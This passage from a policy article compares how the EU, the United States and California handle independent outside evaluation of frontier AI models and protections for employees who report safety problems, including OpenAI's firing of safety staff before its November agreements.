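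The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also asks for independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Officials can compare reports from several companies, which no private evaluator can easily do, but the public has to trust that the AI Office has enough experts to spot a bad test.

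In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes a broader but much less detailed promise. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page document in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify who should do it, what they should see or what they can publish. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It may have had some influence, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November agreements. But a company could claim that almost any outside review complies with it.

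More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed a letter with more specific conditions. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. A law with those conditions would also reduce the pressure METR and Redwood described, because a company couldn't decline the next review in response to a harsh report.

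### Employees who report problems

Employees may know about a problem long before a reviewer arrives. California's Act protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

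This provision leaves out many people who might notice a problem, such as engineers in other departments. It also doesn't cover a safety employee who goes to a newspaper. Outside evaluators aren't on the list of protected recipients either, even if they work on site.

That omission matters because OpenAI fired three safety employees before the November agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and leaves open whether the firings were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that a manager hasn't approved.

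European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. They can go straight to a public authority and, in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, to the press. California could close part of its own gap by adding embedded evaluators to the people employees may lawfully tell. The evaluators would still have to keep trade secrets, so the company would lose little beyond its control over which problems they hear about.
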